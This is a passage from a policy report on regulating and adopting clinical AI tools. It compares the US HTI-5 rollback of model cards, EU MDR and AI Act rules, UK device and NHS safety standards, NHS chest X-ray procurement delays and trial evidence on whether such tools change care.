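In the final rule, ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but concluded that the benefits it had seen did not justify the cost. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The health department expects HTI-5 to save $108.1 million a year, a present value of $1.55 billion. That estimate covers all the changes, so the cost of the model cards can't be worked out from it. The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade body, welcomed several parts of the rule but did not single out the cards in its statement.

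ONC's reliance on FDA leaves a gap. A readmission score that meets the four conditions is not a device, so FDA does not review it. FDA has also chosen not to apply its requirements to prediction tools that are devices but fall under enforcement discretion. For some of these tools, HTI-1 had been the only federal rule requiring the vendor to disclose how the model worked.

ONC intends to use the slimmer programme as a foundation for new FHIR requirements. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says future interfaces should "move beyond read-only interactions" and mentions MCP as a standard that could work alongside FHIR. A requirement for write access could help outside developers who cannot write results into the record, but HTI-5 does not create one.

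### What a hospital now has to request or test

Vendors can still publish model cards voluntarily, and the Coalition for Health AI has its own version, which it introduced in 36 health systems in 2025. A hospital that wants a right to the information now needs to write that right into the contract. The table groups the 31 attributes by subject and shows how a hospital can obtain each kind of information if a vendor does not volunteer it.

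| Information | Number of attributes | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | Contract |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 4 | Contract, or the FDA-authorised labelling if the tool has it |
| Known risks and unsuitable uses | 2 | Contract; local testing may reveal others |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Contract |
| Steps taken to make the output fair | 2 | Contract |
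| Method and setting of external validation | 4 | Contract or published studies |
| Results for accuracy, fairness and effect on outcomes | 5 | Contract for the vendor's results; local testing for the hospital's own |
| Monitoring of accuracy and fairness over time | 4 | Contract for the vendor's process; local monitoring for results |
| Updates and corrections | 2 | Contract |

Local testing cannot replace the contract. A silent trial can show that a sepsis model has an AUROC of 0.75 at one hospital, but it cannot show which patients the vendor trained the model on or how the vendor dated the onset of sepsis. Local testing is still necessary because even a complete model card cannot show how the tool will perform with the hospital's own data. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every update.

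Hospitals also have a legal reason to ask vendors which inputs their tools use. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in healthcare, and its regulations require providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs. The California Department of Justice warned that this would be much harder without model cards. Hospitals still have this duty even though vendors no longer have to list the inputs.

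Large hospital groups may be able to negotiate for this information, but small ones have less leverage. ONC accepted a similar argument elsewhere in HTI-5. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter. Small and rural providers had been especially worried that they could not get vendors to put those protections in contracts. They have the same problem when they ask about a model's training data, and independent hospitals are also less likely to test their models themselves.

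## European and British rules for hospital AI

In the European Union (EU), most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an independent assessment before its maker can sell it, whereas in the United States a company can sell some prediction software without outside review. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which the European Union (2017) adopted to replace older directives, has applied since May 2021. It covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. A program that only stores or forwards records does not count as a medical device.

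### Four classes of risk

The MDR puts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health (class IIb) or to death or irreversible harm (class III). Software that monitors body processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

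Read literally, Rule 11 would put much hospital software in class III, because a wrong decision about almost any acutely ill patient could be fatal. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national representatives, interprets the rule less strictly. Its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025) also considers how much the software's output influences the decision.

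| Role of the output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Less serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses or treats | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives the next step in care | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs staff | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Under this scheme, a sepsis alert that prompts urgent tests would probably be in class IIb. A chest X-ray tool that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist could be in IIa or IIb, depending on the diseases it looks for and the role its maker claims for it. The guidance is not legally binding, so a maker and its assessor can disagree. Few products fall into class I, which OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* calls a small residual category.

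### Notified bodies and changes to a certified tool

The maker of class I software can generally declare for itself that the product meets the rules. Software in any higher class needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews technical files, including the clinical evidence. For class IIa, it has to review the file of only one representative device in each category, so a company with many similar products may have some that no outsider has examined closely.

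National authorities must audit each notified body on site at least once a year and review a sample of its judgements on clinical evidence. If a notified body closes, its certificates can stay valid for nine months, provided another notified body takes responsibility for the devices in writing. A hospital that depends on a certified tool should therefore know which notified body certified it.

After certification, the maker needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. Correcting a spelling mistake on a menu would not need approval, but retraining a chest X-ray model on images from a new brand of machine probably would, and so would extending its use from adults to children.

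The MDR has no equivalent of the change plans that FDA can authorise in advance. The European Commission has proposed adding one, as Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports. The maker would agree the plan with its notified body.

### Models that a European hospital builds for itself

Unlike US law, the MDR has an explicit exemption for devices that hospitals make. Under Article 5(5), a hospital can build and use its own device without a notified body if it meets all of these conditions:

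- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' specific needs, or meet them well enough.
- It gives the national authority information about the device on request, including the reasons for making, modifying and using it.
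- It publishes a declaration that identifies the hospital and the device, and explains any safety requirement the device does not fully meet.
- It documents the design, manufacture, intended purpose and performance in enough detail for the authority to check them, and makes the device accordingly.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.

The device must still meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements. The exemption does not cover industrial-scale production, and national governments can add restrictions.

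The market condition is the hardest for a hospital data-science team to meet. Suppose the team has built a sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.84 on the hospital's live data. If a certified product reaches only 0.75 in a silent trial on the same patients, the team has a reasonable justification for using its own model. If the product also reaches 0.84, a lower price or a preference for open software would not be enough. A better product may also appear later and undermine the justification.

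The ban on transfers prevents small hospitals from using a model that a university hospital has built, unless both belong to the same legal entity. According to Solicitors Journal, the Commission has proposed dropping both conditions. This change would help hospitals without data scientists, though they would be using a model that no notified body had assessed.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies in addition to the MDR. It treats an AI device as "high-risk" if the device needs assessment by a notified body, as nearly all AI software in class IIa or above does. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to the official FAQ on the two laws, explains that this label does not change the device's MDR class. The maker can combine the paperwork and the assessments, provided they cover both laws' requirements.

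Makers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for gaps and bias, build in automatic logging, and design the product so that people can oversee it. Their instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its training data. European hospitals will therefore have a legal right to some of the information that US vendors no longer have to provide.

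A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer". It must follow the maker's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must monitor the system and, if it finds a serious risk, stop using the system and report the problem. Any input data the hospital controls must suit the system's purpose. For a chest X-ray tool, this would include the images that the hospital's routing rule selects. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the maker's duties.

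The AI Act lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, so a hospital that builds its own triage model could have a maker's duties under the Act. This could apply even when the model is built under the MDR's in-house exemption, which removes the need for a notified body and so appears to remove the other ground for classing it as high-risk.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems on the Act's own list and in August 2027 for medical devices. The EU postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the change and took effect on 27 July 2026.

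| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to improve staff's understanding of AI, which the amendment has since relaxed |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for uses on the AI Act's own list, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for makers and deployers of high-risk medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

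Hospitals must already take steps to support AI literacy among staff who use these systems, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Products already on sale when the new duties begin in August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly. A maker that first sells a chest X-ray tool in 2027, for example, can keep selling the same design after that date without meeting the new duties. This spares makers from recertifying products that work well, but also gives them a reason to postpone improvements. The exemption may be shorter for public hospitals, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design has changed.

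A shortage of assessors could cause another delay. The amendment allows notified bodies designated under the MDR to assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months, until late January 2028, six months before the device duties start. A notified body that has not obtained a separate designation under the AI Act by then could not do the assessments when makers need them.

The device dates could also become less important, because a separate European Commission (2025) proposal to revise the MDR would move medical devices out of the AI Act's main regime. Most of the Act would then no longer apply to them directly. The 2026 amendment removed only machinery from that regime, and the law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that AI devices are subject to the high-risk rules. But Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s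 public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December 2026. National governments must also agree before the proposal can become law.

### Record systems and the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, should make it easier for AI tools to access patient records, since the AI Act does not give them that access. The Health Data Space Regulation requires EHR systems to include a component that can send and receive certain health data in a common European format, and another that logs who has viewed the data. Vendors must test these components, declare that they comply and register the system in an EU database, but they do not need a notified body for this.

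The requirements apply from March 2029 to systems that handle patient summaries and electronic prescriptions, and from March 2031 to those that handle medical images, laboratory results and discharge reports. The definition of an EHR system is broad enough to cover most PACS. Record systems that hospitals build for themselves also have until March 2031.

Vendors must not include features that unduly restrict authorised sharing of data, or its export when a hospital changes systems. This should reduce lock-in to the record system. But the duty to exchange standard records does not require a vendor to show another company's risk score in its inpatient list. A device maker that claims its product works with the common components must prove that it does.

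### Registration and clinical safety in the United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, which derive from the EU's older directives, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. Under the British rules, much diagnostic software can be in class I, so its maker can certify it without an outside assessor. Great Britain also accepts devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules.

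The maker must register the device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) before selling it. A maker based abroad needs a UK representative to do this. Registration gives the MHRA a record of the product and who is responsible for it, but does not mean that the agency has tested the product, so a registration number alone is little evidence of accuracy.

England also has two NHS standards for the clinical safety of health software, which have no direct EU counterpart. They apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the maker, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that installs the product. Each requires a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it would be, and what will reduce the risk. The log is the basis for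 a safety case report, which gives the reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The two logs should differ because some hazards arise only after installation. The maker of a chest X-ray tool can record that its model sometimes misses a small pneumothorax. Only the hospital can know that its radiologists might mistake a missing result for a negative one, or that one of its machines often labels chest X-rays as shoulder X-rays. A trust that builds its own model has to meet both standards.

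Hospitals in the UK and the EU must carry out a data-protection impact assessment when their use of personal data is likely to create a high risk. The assessment describes what data the tool uses and why, where the data goes, and how the hospital will protect patients. The hospital usually remains responsible for the data, and the supplier processes it under a contract. If the supplier wants to keep images to train future versions, the hospital needs to assess that as a separate purpose.

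The MHRA plans to change the device rules and has proposed classifying software more by clinical risk, which would move many products out of class I and require an outside assessment of them. To limit the extra work, the agency has also proposed recognising CE marks indefinitely and relying on approvals by some foreign regulators. Since 2024 it has run AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test difficult regulatory questions on real products. In September 2025 the government set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare.

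### One chest X-ray tool in both systems

Suppose a company sells a class IIb chest X-ray tool under the same CE mark to one hospital in Belgium and another in England.

| Document | Belgium | England |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file, with clinical evidence | Maker | Maker, using the same file |
| Certificate | Notified body | The same certificate |
| Declaration of conformity | Maker | Maker, using the same declaration |
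| Registration | Maker, in the EU device database | Maker or its UK representative, with the MHRA |
| Plan for monitoring safety after sale | Maker | Maker |
| Hazard log and safety case for the product | Risk file under the MDR, by the maker | DCB0129 documents, by the maker |
| Hazard log and safety case for the installation | No EU-wide requirement | DCB0160 documents, by the hospital |
| Data-protection impact assessment | Hospital | Hospital |
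| Data-processing contract | Hospital and maker | Hospital and maker |
| AI Act technical documentation | Maker, from August 2028 unless the grace period applies | Not required for sale in England |
| AI Act logs and arrangements for oversight | Hospital, on the same timetable | Not required |

The company can reuse most of its work in the second country, but hospitals cannot share theirs as easily because each has its own equipment, staff and data flows. If 60 English trusts bought the tool, the company would write one safety case for the product, and each trust would write its own for its installation. The trusts could share much of the text, but each would still have to check which hazards applied locally.

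### The time and cost of certification

By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for MDR certificates, and notified bodies had issued 1,990, according to figures the Commission used when it proposed to extend the MDR's deadlines. Certification commonly took 13 to 18 months. These figures cover every kind of medical device and come from a period when thousands of older products needed new certificates, so they are a poor guide to how long a new AI tool would take to certify today.

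Amand-Eeckhout (2026), in *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation of the EU device rules found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The Commission expects its proposed revision of the rules to save about €3.3 billion a year, according to MedTech Dive. That estimate covers the whole device industry and does not show what a small AI company pays. One of the proposed savings is to end the five-year limit on certificates. Notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

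The industry objects most strongly to overlapping assessments. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety under the MDR, and the association argues that a separate process for the AI would repeat this "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

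Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from a group that campaigns on access to medicines and health technology, argues the opposite. It warns that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the duties that give it meaning, and that copying those duties into the MDR later would not close the gap. The two groups partly disagree about what the MDR already covers. The MDR clearly covers clinical validity, but the AI Act is more specific about training data, bias and logs, so the two laws only partly overlap. As a compromise, the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because device law already gives equivalent protection.

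There is better evidence that light regulatory checks let weak products through. In 2021, van Leeuwen and colleagues reviewed 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology and found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of them. Most had reached the market under the older directives, which often let makers certify their own software. The lack of publications does not prove that a product is unsafe, but it left hospitals relying largely on the maker's claims.

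Under the MDR, an assessor would have had to review the evidence for the original Epic Sepsis Model, which performed poorly at Michigan, before its first sale. The assessor might have questioned the use of billing codes to define sepsis or of antibiotics as an input. However, notified bodies rely largely on evidence from the maker. An assessor who accepted Epic's definition of sepsis would have seen the company's own, higher accuracy figures and could well have certified the model.

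A delay in approval can harm or protect patients, depending on the product. Suppose a group of hospitals sees 50 pneumothoraces a month, and its X-ray tool detects 90% of them. If an update would raise detection to 94%, a six-month wait for approval means 12 more missed cases. If the update would lower detection to 86%, the same wait prevents 12 missed cases. Nobody can tell which effect an update will have without testing it, so it is better to speed up testing than to remove it.

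The proposed change to Rule 11 deserves more attention than the dispute over duplicate paperwork. A Commission official told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the aim is to match software classes to clinical risk and avoid high classes where the effect on patients is limited. That is sensible for a tool that sorts routine follow-up appointments, but software that drops to class I would no longer be assessed by a notified body. Because the AI Act's high-risk label depends on that assessment, most of the Act's duties would no longer apply either. Britain, by contrast, plans to move software out of class I.

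## Buying, approving and installing a tool: evidence from 66 NHS trusts

In June 2023, NHS England announced a £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund to help hospitals adopt tools that analyse chest X-rays and CT scans. It expected trusts to be using the tools by that December. In June 2025, 18 months later, 43 of the 66 trusts in the programme were using one. Suppliers had to show that they met UK device rules before bidding, so most of the delay came from buying and installing the tools.

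Researchers followed the programme while it was under way, so the delay is unusually well documented. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first phase of their evaluation, which ran from March to September 2024. They interviewed hospital staff and suppliers in 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. A fuller report on the same phase, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), adds scoring rules, costs and longer quotations from staff.

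The money went to 12 imaging networks, groups of trusts that work together on radiology. Their 66 members made up just over half of England's 124 acute trusts. (NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* page gives the number as 64.) Each network had to choose one tool for all its trusts. Ten networks took part in the evaluation. Nine of them wanted a tool for X-rays and one wanted a tool for CT. Most wanted it to find signs of cancer and move urgent scans up the queue. Five also wanted it to detect misplaced feeding tubes, a priority for trusts where these had caused safety incidents.

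### The planned and actual dates

NHS England planned for networks to sign contracts in November 2023 and for trusts to start using the tools a month later. The researchers studied three networks in depth, and all three missed both dates.

| Contract signed | First use | Months late at signing | Months late at first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | September 2024 | 4 | 9 |
| May 2024 | July 2024 | 6 | 7 |
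| September 2024 | January 2025 | 10 | 13 |

The three networks first used their tools a combined 29 months late, and 20 months of that delay came before they signed contracts. Buying the tools therefore caused more of the delay before first use than installing them did. Installation still took two to six months instead of one, and trusts in the first two networks were still going live as late as December 2024.

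Across the whole programme, the first trusts went live in spring 2024, and 24 of the 66 were using a tool by November.

### Panels that struggled to compare tenders

Approved suppliers could bid to any network. Each network received between four and nine tenders, averaging 6.6, and set up a panel to score them. The panels included radiologists, radiographers and IT specialists, but some members told the researchers they did not know enough about AI to distinguish between the tenders.

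Suppliers submitted so much material with their tenders, some of it highly technical, that panel members could easily miss important details. Few suppliers had adapted their tenders to the network. For example, their diagrams of how the tool would connect did not match the IT systems listed in the specification. Some networks asked panel members to score only the criteria in their own field. A demonstration on the network's own imaging systems would also have helped, though it would show only that the tool could connect. To compare accuracy, a panel would need to run every supplier's tool on the same set of past local X-rays.

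Networks also differed in how they weighted quality, which counted for between 40% and 80% of the score, and price, which counted for between 20% and 50%. These differences can change the winner. Suppose one tool scores 90 for quality and 50 for price, while a cheaper one scores 75 and 90. The first tool wins by 82 to 78 if quality counts for 80% and price for 20%, but loses by 82.5 to 70 if each counts for 50%. In practice, most of the winning tools had the highest quality score. Every network had to consider equality, but this rarely affected the choice, and some interviewees called it "box-ticking".

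Sixteen suppliers submitted tenders, and ten panels assessed about 66 tenders in total. Two suppliers won contracts, one with six of the ten networks and the other with three, while the last network was still choosing. Hughes (2024), in *AI chest X-ray tool made available to radiologists*, names Annalise.ai as the choice of six networks in the programme.

Ramsay and colleagues therefore suggest that the NHS consider buying such tools nationally, which would leave networks more time for installation. The duplication in this programme supports this. However, a poor national choice would affect every trust, much as the original Epic Sepsis Model affected hundreds of US hospitals. A national panel could reduce this risk by testing the tools itself and letting networks choose from two or three good ones.

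### Disputes with losing suppliers, and who could sign

Ten separate competitions produced more than 50 losing tenders, and every network received queries from suppliers it had turned down. Some suppliers wanted feedback for their next tender, while others alleged bias or brought legal challenges. A radiologist who led the work at one trust called these challenges the "lengthiest bit" of the purchase. Several network staff had never dealt with anything similar. NHS England discussed the disputes with them at weekly meetings, but each network had to rely on its own procurement and legal teams.

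The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so the trusts still had to arrange these after a supplier was chosen. Some networks asked one trust to lead on the contract and had the others agree in a memorandum to adopt it. In other networks, each trust completed its own contract. These arrangements delayed preparations by several weeks.

### Repeating the installation in each trust

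Trusts in the same network often had different PACS and RIS suppliers from one another, so engineers had to connect the same AI tool separately at each trust. Staff then ran past scans through the tool to check that images and results went to the right places. Some trusts also ran a silent trial before the tool went live. The work took longer when the AI supplier had never connected its product to NHS systems before.

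One network had already bought a single PACS for all its trusts. Its lead, a consultant radiologist, quoted a colleague who said projects like this were usually like "skateboarding on gravel", but in this network it was more like skateboarding on concrete. Another network used the programme as an opportunity to move its trusts to a common PACS, which delayed the AI tool but should make later tools easier to install.

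Some problems came from working habits. A radiographer described a disagreement that a technical test would not have revealed: colleagues started using new codes for reporting scans, but the radiologists disliked the wording and told them to stop.

### Safety and data-protection approvals

Each trust also had to approve the documents that English rules require, including a hazard log and a data-protection impact assessment. Trusts had their own templates, and many could not or would not process a form in another trust's format, so a network could not write one set of documents for all its trusts.

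Some of the committees that approved these documents met infrequently. A form that needs approval from two monthly committees in turn can take two months to be approved if it just misses the first meeting. At one trust, the clinical safety officer avoided such a wait by joining an extended project meeting and assessing the hazard documents there.

A radiologist who led one network complained that safety approval generated a lot of documents without changing what anyone did. But at another site, the hazard assessment showed that the trust could not restrict access to the imaging system person by person, so staff might use the AI tool before they had been trained. The trust decided to keep a training log, though it recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often. This example supports doing a safety review at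 each trust, but not making each trust fill in a different form.

### Staff with other jobs to do

The purchase coincided with winter, the busiest time of year, and with strikes by junior doctors. Many trusts had no project manager for the installation, so radiographers, radiologists and PACS staff ran it on top of their usual work. "We are literally just treading water," one radiographer told the researchers. NHS England had intended the tools to relieve a shortage of radiology staff, but those staff first had to spend time installing them.

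In eight networks, the plan was for the supplier to train a few "super users", who would then train their colleagues, but neither group had protected time for this. Some staff had received no training by October 2024, often because their trust had not gone live, and some who had taken a course still did not feel confident. Senior clinicians also worried about who would be accountable if the tool and the radiologist both missed a disease, which the training did not address.

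NHS England released the money only after networks had supplied baseline data, which showed their performance before the tools arrived. Seven networks struggled to do this quickly, because the data was in separate systems that many trusts could not link automatically. One network collected the data centrally to spare its trusts the work. Measuring whether a tool helps requires baseline data, but the same few people often had to produce it while preparing for installation.

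### What the installation cost

Neither report gives a total cost. Suppliers charged for set-up and for processing scans, but their prices were commercially sensitive. The fund would have provided about £318,000 per trust if divided equally. Stotles' *Provision of a Chest X Ray AI Imaging Solution*, a copy of a procurement notice, values one Annalise.ai contract under the fund at £65,000. It omits the buyer and the number of scans covered, so it is a poor guide to what other trusts paid.

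The projects took staff time that was easy to overlook. Ramsay and colleagues found no dedicated funding for training or for preparing the safety documents, and any extra IT equipment was likely to come out of existing budgets. They did not measure staff hours. As an illustration, if three people at each trust spent half a day a week on the project for six months, that would take 39 working days per trust, or more than 2,500 across all 66.

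Delays after signing can also waste money. One network lead worried that installation would use up a two-year contract. If the two years started in March 2024, when the first of the three networks signed, a trust that went live that December would have 15 months of use left.

### What helped, and how strong the evidence is

Staff most often credited dedicated project managers with moving projects forward. These managers arranged meetings, kept track of deadlines and knew whom to ask for each approval. One network's project manager said the trust with its own project manager was "flying ahead" of the others. Six networks also stressed the value of a clinical champion, a respected clinician who understood AI and could guide the project through the trust's procedures. NHS England supplied a template for the specification, and experienced networks shared their documents with newer ones. Suppliers'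 staff joined planning meetings and helped write the documents.

All of this evidence comes from interviews and observation, and the researchers did not compare otherwise similar trusts with and without these advantages. A trust that could afford a project manager may also have had a better IT department. Still, appointing a project manager plausibly saves time, because somebody has to do that work anyway.

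The study probably understates how difficult the programme was, because one of the two networks that did not take part was having severe problems with implementation. The researchers examined only six of the 66 trusts in depth and did not interview patients or carers. They finished too early to study daily use or effects on care, which were left to a second phase. The trusts had national funding and support, so a hospital that buys a tool by itself may face different problems.

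### Extending the tools to every trust by 2029

On 11 June 2026, the government announced another £20 million to put AI chest X-ray tools in every NHS trust in England by 2029 (Digital Health, *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS*, 2026). About half of the trusts already had one. The government said in *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* that the tools had helped more than 4 million patients get a faster diagnosis or all-clear for lung cancer. However, in a randomised trial at five trusts, using AI to prioritise X-rays did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis (UCLH BRC, *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*).

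The timetable looks achievable if buying goes faster this time. Between November 2024 and June 2025, 19 more trusts went live, or nearly three a month. At that pace, another 60 would take just under two years. The trusts that did not join the original fund may be less prepared, though, and the budget could be tight. £20 million would give 60 new trusts about £333,000 each, close to the average in the first programme. If the money also has to pay for renewing existing contracts, there would be about £161,000 for each of the 124 acute trusts.

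NHS England may change how it buys these tools. In November 2025 it consulted suppliers on a commercial strategy for software that checks chest X-rays for lung cancer in patients referred by GPs. The notice, *Artificial Intelligence derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2025), lists April 2027 as the date for inviting tenders and July 2027 as the start of a one-year contract. NHS England described those dates as nominal and had not set a budget.

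### How a US hospital approves a tool

A US hospital must do much of the same work without a national list of suppliers that have already passed basic checks. The Joint Commission, which sets standards for US hospitals and accredits them, published guidance on this with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025, titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. When the two organisations announced their partnership, Joint Commission (2025) said it would reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations. The table compares the steps the guidance recommends, along with a liability agreement, with those in the English programme.

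| Step | NHS trust in the programme | US hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | National check of the supplier, then approval by the trust | The hospital's own check of each supplier |
| Data agreements | Impact assessment and data-processing contract | Business associate agreement and limits on other uses of data |
| Choice and clinical approval | Network panel chooses; trust approves safety documents | AI committee or an existing committee |
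| Liability | Contract signed by a lead trust or each trust | Contract negotiated by the hospital |
| Local testing | Past scans, then a silent trial at some trusts | Testing by the hospital, the supplier or both |

The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that a hospital make a formal group responsible for choosing and overseeing AI tools. The group can be an existing committee, but it should be able to draw on clinicians, executives, IT and security staff, compliance experts, and representatives of the patients and staff whom the tools affect. They also recommend that the hospital's board receive regular updates.

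A committee has limited time, so it needs to decide which tools to scrutinise most. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition that advises the US government on threats to healthcare, suggests that hospitals first ask whether they need AI for the problem, then assign the tool one of four levels of risk. Email autocomplete is low-risk, decision support that leaves the final decision to a clinician is medium, automated triage is high, and diagnosis without a doctor's review is critical. Some tools fit more than one level. A sepsis alert leaves the decision to a clinician, which suggests medium, but the guide also lists predictive models that influence treatment planning as high-risk. To treat suppliers consistently, committees will need to agree in advance how to classify such tools.

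The Joint Commission and CHAI's minimum security protections are encryption, strict access control, regular security checks and a plan for responding to a breach. Reviewing only the supplier may not be enough, because its product may depend on subcontractors or open-source software that the hospital does not know about. Security review can be slow, as it was for the University of Wisconsin's opioid-screening tool.

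**Data agreements.** The Health Sector Coordinating Council reports that some suppliers refuse to sign a hospital's version of the business associate agreement. HIPAA, the main US privacy law, no longer protects data once the supplier has properly removed patients' identities, so a supplier could use a hospital's de-identified X-rays to train a new product unless the contract forbids it. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that contracts list the permitted uses, ban attempts to re-identify patients and let the hospital audit the supplier. *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises hospitals to consider also restricting the use of prompts, outputs and usage records for training.

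**Liability.** The same law firm recommends strong indemnities, which are promises by the supplier to cover certain losses. The limits on an indemnity matter as much as the indemnity itself. Suppose an injured patient wins $1 million because a tool missed a fracture, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of $100,000. The hospital or its insurer could then have to pay the other $900,000.

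A hospital also needs evidence of what went wrong. If the supplier changed the model a month before the error, the hospital may not know that the change caused it. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* (2025) therefore includes access to performance data, deadlines for reporting and fixing a loss of accuracy, and the right to approve significant changes to the algorithm. Suppliers with many customers may resist the right of approval, because they would have to maintain an old version for each hospital that refused an update.

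**Local testing.** The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to find out before buying how the supplier tested the tool, how it checked for bias and whether it will test or adjust the tool on data that represents their own patients. The end of mandatory model cards gives hospitals more reason to put these requests in writing. The contract should also specify who will monitor the tool after go-live.

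These are recommendations, and the Joint Commission and CHAI do not estimate how many staff hours they require. In May 2026, CHAI (2026) published eight "playbooks" that explain in more detail how to put them into practice, including one on outside suppliers. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate in June. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certificate assesses how an organisation manages AI and does not cover individual products. A certified hospital could still buy an inaccurate tool, though it should be more likely to notice the inaccuracy. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certificate.

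The law firm Baker Donelson suggests in *AI Governance in Health Care* that a hospital could also use certification in court as evidence of responsible practice, and that hospitals without a comparable system may face closer scrutiny as these standards spread. That could put small providers at a disadvantage. A July 2026 CHAI presentation for community health centres, published by CHCANYS, lists stretched compliance teams, staff turnover and little power to negotiate with vendors among their difficulties. A provider with these problems has another reason to wait for its EHR vendor's version of a tool.

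## Whether installed tools change care

A prediction benefits a patient only if it leads staff to change the patient's care in time. In MARS-ED, a randomised trial at a university hospital in Maastricht, emergency doctors saw a machine-learning risk score for some patients after making an initial assessment and plan. The score was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.84, but ReachMD reports that the doctors changed the treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients. Lengths of stay and use of intensive care were similar with and without the score. A risk score adds little information when the doctor already knows that the patient is very ill.

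The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis warnings had measured effects on real patients. The other 8 only built a model and tested its accuracy.

### The LungIMPACT trial

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, a much larger trial of a chest X-ray tool. The trial ran at five NHS trusts from July 2023 to December 2024 and covered adults whose GP had requested a chest X-ray. Qure.ai's qXR tool analysed every X-ray, and the person reporting on it could always see the tool's marks.

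The researchers randomised days rather than patients. On some days at each site, the tool also sent an alert to the worklist for every X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report it first. On the other days it sent no alerts, so the trial tested only the effect of reordering the queue. Of the 93,326 X-rays analysed, 45,987 came from days with prioritisation.

| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
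|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
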